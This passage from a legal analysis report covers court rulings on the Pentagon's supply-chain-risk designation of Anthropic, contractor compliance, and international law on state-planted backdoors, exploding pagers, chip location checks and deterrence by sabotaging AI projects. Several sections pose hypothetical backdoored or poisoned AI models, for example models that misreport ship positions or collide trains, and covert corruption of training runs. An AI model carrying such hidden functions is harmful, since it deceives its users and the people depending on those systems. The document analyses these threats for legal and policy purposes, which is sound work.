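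The Department's own instructions from 2012 supported this reading, describing the risk as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Section 3252 also does not require the hearings that the government normally gives contractors before barring them. Lin thought this was presumably because Congress expected most of the adversaries to be foreign and to have no right to such hearings.

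She also found the Department's reasons inadequate. The Department had not explained in its records how Anthropic could disable a deployed model or which less intrusive measures officials had considered. Its behaviour also did not suggest that it saw Anthropic as a saboteur. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to keep supplying Claude. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Later in the spring, officials discussed working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

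Lin set aside the designation and granted a permanent injunction, but she stressed that the Department could choose whichever AI supplier it liked. Her judgment did not cover the FASCSA exclusion, which only the D.C. Circuit could review.

### How the D.C. Circuit read "manipulate"

The D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA exclusion on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Their argument about the statute has five steps.

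1. Section 4713 covers "any person", so a supplier need not be an adversary.
2. To "manipulate" something can mean to "arrange, operate, or control" it, according to the opinion as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. A developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating its design and operation in this sense.
3. The training affects what the model does for the government. If Claude refuses a task, the user cannot use it for that task.
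4. The Department therefore had a risk to act on. Katsas went further and called the manipulation a "certainty", because Anthropic says openly that it trains restrictions into Claude.
5. The supplier's motive does not matter. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic argued that "sabotage" and "maliciously" show that the whole definition concerns hostile acts. The majority disagreed because "manipulate" appears twice in the definition and does not always imply a bad motive. It also compared section 4713 with section 3252, where "adversary" and "subvert" suggest hostility. Katsas and Rao could therefore accept Lin's reading of section 3252 and still rule against Anthropic under section 4713.

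Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She used the specific words in the list to interpret the general words at the end, as a defendant might with the definition of war material in the sabotage laws. If a hotel forbids "shouting, playing loud music or otherwise making noise", a guest can still talk quietly, even though talking makes noise. Similarly, Henderson read "otherwise manipulate" as covering only subversive or deceptive manipulation. Anthropic's restrictions were neither subversive nor deceptive, because the company had told the Department about them.

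Each reading has trouble explaining one of Congress's choices. If any deliberate change to a product's function is manipulation, introducing an unwanted function is already covered, and it is hard to see why Congress added "maliciously". Limiting section 4713 to hostile acts does not easily explain why Congress replaced "subvert" with "manipulate" only four months after making the older wording permanent. Congress may have wanted to cover thieves and disloyal employees as well as foreign adversaries, which would explain "any person" but not the change of verb. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe the threats it had in mind.

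Under the majority's reading, nearly every deliberate design choice can count as manipulation, so the main limits on the power are the requirements that exclusion be necessary and that no less intrusive measure be reasonably available. The majority applied both leniently. Anthropic said the Department could have ended its contracts without labeling the company a threat. Katsas and Rao answered that ending them for the same stated reasons would have hurt its reputation just as much, and noted that Anthropic's reported value had since risen above $900 billion. They also accepted that Hegseth could cut ties with Anthropic completely instead of reviewing every system that used Claude.

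### The constitutional rulings

The two courts also disagreed about the First Amendment, which prohibits the government from punishing protected speech. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. Michael's memo said that the risk had increased partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance". The D.C. Circuit found that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and had never retaliated during the company's earlier years of advocacy.

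The Department kept negotiating after Anthropic spoke out, and both courts used this to support their conclusions. The D.C. Circuit took it as a sign that speech was not the problem. Lin thought it showed that the Department did not really fear sabotage and would still have taken a deal after making an example of the company.

Lin held that due process required giving Anthropic a chance to respond before the measures took effect. The D.C. Circuit held that a prompt opportunity afterwards was enough because the Department needed to act quickly. The courts reviewed different measures on different evidence, so both judgments can remain in force, but they give future suppliers conflicting guidance on how much criticism is safe.

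### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit. According to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Anthropic also argues that Hegseth bypassed FASCSA's notice procedure, that the ruling conflicts with the court's earlier decisions on due process, and that the majority ignored direct evidence of retaliation.

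A week later, the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians filed in support of Anthropic, according to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) summarises its argument that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance. That argument is hard to reconcile with the majority's definition of "manipulate", which could apply to most software suppliers.

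The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence, and full-court rehearings are rare.

### Three other suppliers

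The effects of the two rulings are easier to see with suppliers whose conduct differs from Anthropic's in one respect or another.

Suppose a developer secretly trains a backdoor into a model so that it misreports the position of certain ships. The majority and Henderson would both treat this as a supply-chain risk under section 4713, and it would almost certainly satisfy section 3252 if the developer was working for a hostile state. The government might struggle to prove the developer's intent beyond reasonable doubt in a sabotage trial, but it needs only enough evidence of a risk to exclude the supplier. It could therefore act on a suspicious test result and some worrying messages, and might exclude an honest company by mistake.

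A supplier might openly restrict how its product is used, as when a drone maker programs its drones not to fly near hospitals and says so in the manual. Under Lin's reading of section 3252, the maker is not an adversary, and under Henderson's reading of section 4713, it has not deceived anyone. Under the majority's reading, it has manipulated the drone's operation, and the Department could exclude the maker if it found the restriction dangerous enough. Henderson warned that a contractor in this position must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

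The outcome would be less clear if the hospital rule were only in the contract and the drone could fly anywhere. The maker would not yet have manipulated anything. But the majority also relied on the risk that Anthropic would enforce its contractual limits through future training, and the drone maker could similarly add its rule to the next version of the software.

The National Law Review suggests that the government could now designate an ordinary software company as a supply-chain risk because its updates might "manipulate" an application, or because it can cut off customers who don't pay. The court did not decide whether either reason would justify a designation. An agency would still have to show that exclusion was necessary, which should be difficult if it can test updates before installing them.

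The supplier's own motives may matter least in this last case. Both statutes refer to what someone might do to a product, and neither says that person must be the supplier. If thieves could take over a company's update system, as they took over LiteLLM's build pipeline, the company could arguably be a supply-chain risk even under the narrower readings, because the thieves would be acting with malice. An agency might therefore be able to exclude a careless but honest supplier without relying on the majority's broad definition.

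CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the decision troubling and says it increases uncertainty for contractors. CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The uncertainty is real because a supplier can't tell from the definition alone which product features the government will object to.

### What contractors must do now

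The FASCSA exclusion remains in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat it as an active requirement until a court or the Department changes it. The California judgment removed Hegseth's much wider ban on doing any business with Anthropic, but it did not lift this exclusion.

The exclusion applies to contractors through their contract terms, mainly clause 52.204-30 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rules. The clause forbids contractors from providing or using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". The standard version introduced in 2023 also requires them to check SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, for new orders at least every three months. A contractor that finds an excluded product in its work must report it within three business days and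 send further details within another ten business days.

A contractor should first check each of its contracts for this clause and for any later change that names Anthropic. It then has to find out where it uses Claude. Some uses will be indirect, such as through another company's coding tool that sends requests to Claude, so the contractor will need to ask its suppliers. An AI bill of materials should make this much faster if it also lists rented models. The contractor also has to include the standard clause in its subcontracts, so its subcontractors need to do the same search.

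How much the contractor must remove depends on what each use is for. An engineering firm that designs landing gear for the Air Force must stop using Claude to write software for that contract, but the FASCSA exclusion does not stop it from using Claude on a separate project for an airline. If the firm's personnel department uses a tool built on Claude, the tool indirectly supports every contract the firm has. According to the National Law Review, it is unclear whether the clause covers such indirect use. Some firms may find it simpler to remove Claude altogether.

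It is also unclear how the exclusion applies to work that Claude has already done. Trade associations told the California court that their members had no clear guidance on products containing Anthropic-assisted work. A firm that logs which model produced which code can at least tell the contracting officer what is affected and ask for a written answer.

Many contractors have also received requests to certify that they do not use Anthropic's products. These requests vary, and some may go beyond what the contract requires. Before signing, a contractor should check whether the certification covers the whole company or only work under the contract, and whether it covers products in which Claude is an undisclosed component. A knowingly false certification can lead to claims for triple damages under the False Claims Act, so a narrow certification backed by records is safer than a broad one the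 company has not checked.

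## Compromises made or ordered by states

International law governs whether a government wrongs another country when it plants a compromised component or pays someone to do it. Apart from a treaty rule on certain explosive devices, no binding rule deals specifically with compromised components. States have agreed on a voluntary standard for supply chains, but lawyers must otherwise apply general rules about sovereignty, intervention, force and war.

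### The UN norm on hidden functions

In 2015, a UN group of government experts recommended eleven norms for how states should use information technology, and the General Assembly called on its members to be guided by them. Under norm (i), states should take reasonable steps to protect the supply chain and "seek to prevent" the spread of malicious tools and the use of "harmful hidden functions".

Experts from 25 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, reaffirmed the norm in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021). They counted backdoors among the hidden functions it covers. They suggested that states prohibit anyone from introducing such functions and that products be independently certified.

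The norm is not binding, and the experts wrote that norms do not prohibit anything that international law otherwise allows. It covers what states should prevent, but does not clearly prohibit them from planting backdoors themselves. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group, argues that governments have clearly not understood it as a ban on attacking supply chains, and wants a new norm that explicitly bans such attacks.

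A working group open to all UN members finished its talks in July 2025. In the United Nations' *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025), states repeated their concern about hidden functions, called for manufacturers to put security before speed to market, and stressed the need to protect AI systems and their training data. Kastelic (2026) reports in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* that Japan and Italy proposed software bills of materials during the talks as a way to carry out norm (i). Some states also proposed new norms on AI, but the group could not agree on any new norms.

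A permanent UN forum, the Global Mechanism, has taken over this work. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia again called for legally binding agreements at the forum's first full session in July 2026. Many Western states would rather governments follow the existing norms. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* points out that any state can in effect veto a proposal, because the forum decides by consensus. A binding ban on backdoors therefore looks unlikely for now.

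### One backdoor under four rules

Suppose a government plants a backdoor in the AI system that a foreign railway uses to plan timetables and control signals. The government could use the backdoor to copy passenger records, make the timetables worse, or make two trains collide.

| Rule | Copied records | Worse timetables | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Disputed | Probably a violation if the disruption is serious, for states that accept the rule | A violation, for states that accept the rule |
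| Prohibited intervention | Generally not | Only if coercive | Only if coercive |
| Ban on the use of force | No | Probably not | Probably a violation |
| Law of armed conflict, during a war | Generally allowed | Depends on the target and on what counts as an attack | Unlawful if aimed at civilians |

These rules help the victim only if it can connect the backdoor to a state. A state is responsible for its own agencies and for hackers who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. A volunteer who plants a backdoor to please a foreign government may meet the foreign-power element in UK sabotage law, but that does not make the government responsible.

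The 2021 experts agreed that tracing an attack to a country may not be enough to blame that country, and that accusations should be substantiated. States disagree about how much proof is needed. Kastelic reports that Russia wanted "undisputable technical facts", while China, Cuba and Pakistan favoured an impartial international body. The United States and several European countries regard attribution as each state's own decision.

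### Sovereignty and spying

All UN members accept that sovereignty applies to computer systems on their territory. They disagree about whether violating sovereignty is unlawful in itself or sovereignty is only the principle behind other rules, such as the ban on intervention.

The UK takes the second view. Its Attorney General said in 2018 that he was not persuaded that there was a separate sovereignty rule for cyber operations. France's defence ministry wrote in 2019 that breaking into French systems could by itself violate sovereignty. Germany accepted the rule in 2021 but excluded negligible effects. France could therefore consider a dormant backdoor in the railway's system unlawful, while Germany probably would not yet, and the UK would not.

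The 2025 report did not resolve this. States agreed that conduct short of force "may, depending on the circumstances" be contrary to sovereignty, and each side can interpret that wording to fit its own position.

The disagreement matters most for stolen data, because no general treaty bans spying in peacetime and most governments do it. In 2020, investigators found that hackers had put a backdoor in updates to Orion, a network-management program made by the US company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the updates. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service and imposed sanctions, but many lawyers saw the operation as ordinary espionage on a large scale.

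Brazil disagrees, and told the UN in 2021 that intercepting another state's telecommunications violates sovereignty. A middle position is that spying is not unlawful in itself, but the method can be. On this view, a spy who damages thousands of systems to read the files on ten of them may have broken international law by causing that damage. The spy may also have committed a crime under the victim's domestic law, regardless of international law.

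### Intervention and force

In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that intervention is unlawful when a state uses coercion over matters that another state may decide freely, such as its foreign policy. A government is clearly using coercion if it disrupts a neighbour's railway until the neighbour drops a trade policy, but not if it only reads the railway's passenger records.

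Secret degradation is harder to classify, because a country can hardly give in to pressure it does not know about. The UK has offered a broader test, under which depriving a state of control over such matters can be enough. In 2022 its Attorney General gave the example of disabling hospital computers. Under that test, a poisoned model that secretly ruins a country's medical triage could be an unlawful intervention even if nobody makes a demand.

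The UN Charter also bans the threat or use of force. States that have published their views mostly compare an operation's scale and effects with those of a conventional attack. A backdoor that makes trains collide would probably count as a use of force, because bombing the track could cause the same deaths. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges by altering their control systems. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), a study of international law and cyber warfare, reports that some of its experts thought Stuxnet even amounted to an armed attack, the level at which a state may use force in self-defence.

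A model that merely performs badly would rarely come close to being a use of force. France and the Netherlands have left open whether an operation without physical damage could count as force, and a poisoned model that brought down a country's banking system would raise that question.

### Armed conflict and the pagers in Lebanon

The law of armed conflict applies only during a war. It generally allows spying, and it allows attacks on military objectives as long as the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. An army may therefore sabotage a model that its enemy uses to choose targets. Whether it may sabotage a model that sets railway timetables depends largely on whether the trains carry troops. Governments disagree about whether disabling a system without causing physical damage counts as an "attack". The International Committee of the Red Cross believes it can, whereas Israel requires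 physical damage.

On 17 September 2024, pagers used by members of the armed group Hezbollah exploded across Lebanon, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The explosions caused thousands of casualties. Experts quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *Did Middle East device attack violate international law?* thought the attackers might have infiltrated the supply chain and hidden explosives in the devices before delivery. Israel's prime minister later acknowledged approving the operation.

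The legal debate has centred on Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on mines and booby-traps that binds both Israel and Lebanon. Article 7(2) bans booby-traps and "other devices" in the form of apparently harmless portable objects that are "specifically designed and constructed to contain explosive material". Brian Finucane of the International Crisis Group argued in Just Security that this ban is absolute and applies regardless of the intended target. *Israel's Use of Exploding Pagers May Violate International Law* (Giacomo, 2024) quotes his conclusion that there was "a strong basis" for finding a violation.

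Laurie Blank, a law professor quoted in the same Lincoln Daily News article, believed that the attack was "most likely lawful" and might not have involved booby-traps. The treaty defines a booby-trap as something that "functions unexpectedly" when a person disturbs a harmless-looking object or does something apparently safe, whereas these pagers exploded on a remote signal. But the treaty's definition of "other devices" includes some that an attacker sets off remotely, so Article 7(2) may still cover the pagers.

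The wording of the ban leaves another possible defence. The general definition of a booby-trap covers objects "designed, constructed or adapted" to kill, but Article 7(2) omits "adapted". A lawyer could argue that the ban therefore does not cover a real pager with explosives added later. The argument is much weaker if the explosives were put in when the pagers were made. Lucas Roorda, in Opinio Juris' *Is it Cake?* (2024), also rejects the objection that an Israeli declaration limits the treaty's scope, because he does not regard the declaration as a formal reservation.

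Article 7(2) could cover a graphics card with explosives inside, since a person can carry it, but not a backdoor made only of software. If a tampered vision model steers a drone into a crowd, no harmless-looking object contains a hidden explosive, so lawyers would have to apply the ordinary rules on targeting.

An attacker who uploads a deadly model to a public hub would find those rules hard to satisfy, because anyone might download it. The Lieber Institute's *Exploding Pagers and the Law* concludes that rigged pagers could in principle be used without striking indiscriminately. The same may be true of a backdoor whose trigger exists only on one military system, but its makers would have to be confident that it could not activate anywhere else.

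### Nvidia's H20 and location checks on chips

Nvidia made its H20 AI chip less powerful than its best products so that it could sell the chip in China under US export rules. On 31 July 2025, China's cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20. The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that the regulator was concerned that location features could give the United States access to secure systems. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and later said they had no kill switches or spyware either.

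The regulator had a reason to ask, because members of the US Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act that May. Their aim was to stop smugglers from buying chips legally in a country such as Malaysia and sending them on to China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the most discussed method. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The time this takes limits how far away the chip can be:

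maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur contacts a chip and receives its reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away, so it cannot be in China. A slow network can make a chip that has not been smuggled look too distant, but a smuggler would have to copy a distant chip's secret key to make it look close. However, the smuggler can keep the chip offline so that it never replies.

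The Chip Security Act may not require anything inside the chip. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have counted periodic audits at the customer's site as verification. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the current version requires either location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported advanced chips. In early December 2026, congressional leaders approved adding the bill to the final annual defence bill. It was not yet law, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

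On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require some AI cloud providers outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for checking which chips they have and where the chips are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

### When a disclosed function is a compromise

A location check that a public law requires is not a "hidden" function in the UN norm's sense. A cloud provider in Malaysia that agrees to the check by contract has not received a tampered product. The check gives the US government a way to enforce its export rules. The Chinese buyer of a smuggled chip will see it as surveillance, but that buyer never had Nvidia's agreement or a US licence.

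The hardest case is a Chinese company that buys a permitted chip. Even if it knows about the check, it may be unable to confirm that the software does nothing else. It also has to trust every future update from a supplier that must obey US law. US officials had similar worries about Kaspersky's antivirus software when they removed it from government networks. In both cases, disclosure gives the buyer a chance to refuse but does not remove the risk.

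Whether a law requires a chip function matters less than what the function can do. A chip that only answers a signal reveals its identity and rough location. If a chip accepts a remote command to stop working, anyone who has the command, including a thief, could shut down a hospital's computers. It is hard to call the function a compromise if the buyer can inspect the software, block its connections and keep using the chip. But disclosing the function before the sale offers little protection if the seller can secretly expand it afterward.

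International law would probably treat the sale of a chip with a disclosed check as ordinary trade. If a government later used the check to disable a foreign ministry's data centre, lawyers would judge that act by its effects, as they would the use of any other backdoor.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of compromise could keep the peace because major powers may soon deter each other through "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM). The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War.

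Hendrycks and colleagues argue that governments fear being dominated by a country with a far more capable AI, and would rather wreck its project than let it succeed. Rivals could begin with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, then move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. If every government expects this, none has much reason to race for such an AI. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks, and that careful management could make it stable.

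One difficulty is that rivals must agree on what kind of project would provoke sabotage and be able to detect when someone starts one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that deterrence requires security at AI projects to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the work. Better supply-chain security would upset that balance. A laboratory that rebuilds its software independently, verifies every dataset and inspects its chips itself is harder for everyone to sabotage, including the states that are supposed to deter it.

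*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if covert sabotage and cyberattacks stop working, only the threat of missiles remains, which would make deterrence dangerously unstable. Even without missiles, a victim may not know how far the sabotage will go. A government that finds one poisoned dataset might suspect that its weapons systems are compromised too and retaliate against an attack that nobody was planning.

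Covert sabotage is a poor way to send a warning. A training run can also fail because of a bug, a bad idea or a disloyal employee, and the laboratory may never find out the cause. If it does not realise that a rival was responsible, it will try again. If the rival admits responsibility, the laboratory can look for the compromised component and replace it, so the same method may not work twice. A third country could also sabotage both sides and let them blame each other.

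MAIM also has a legal problem. The UN Charter bans threats of force, and a threat is generally lawful only if carrying it out would be lawful. A state that threatens to bomb a data centre would need to show that it could do so in self-defence, which is difficult when the danger is a model that does not exist yet. Threatening to corrupt a training run falls below the level of force, but using that threat to make another government abandon its AI programme looks very much like coercion over a matter that government may decide freely.
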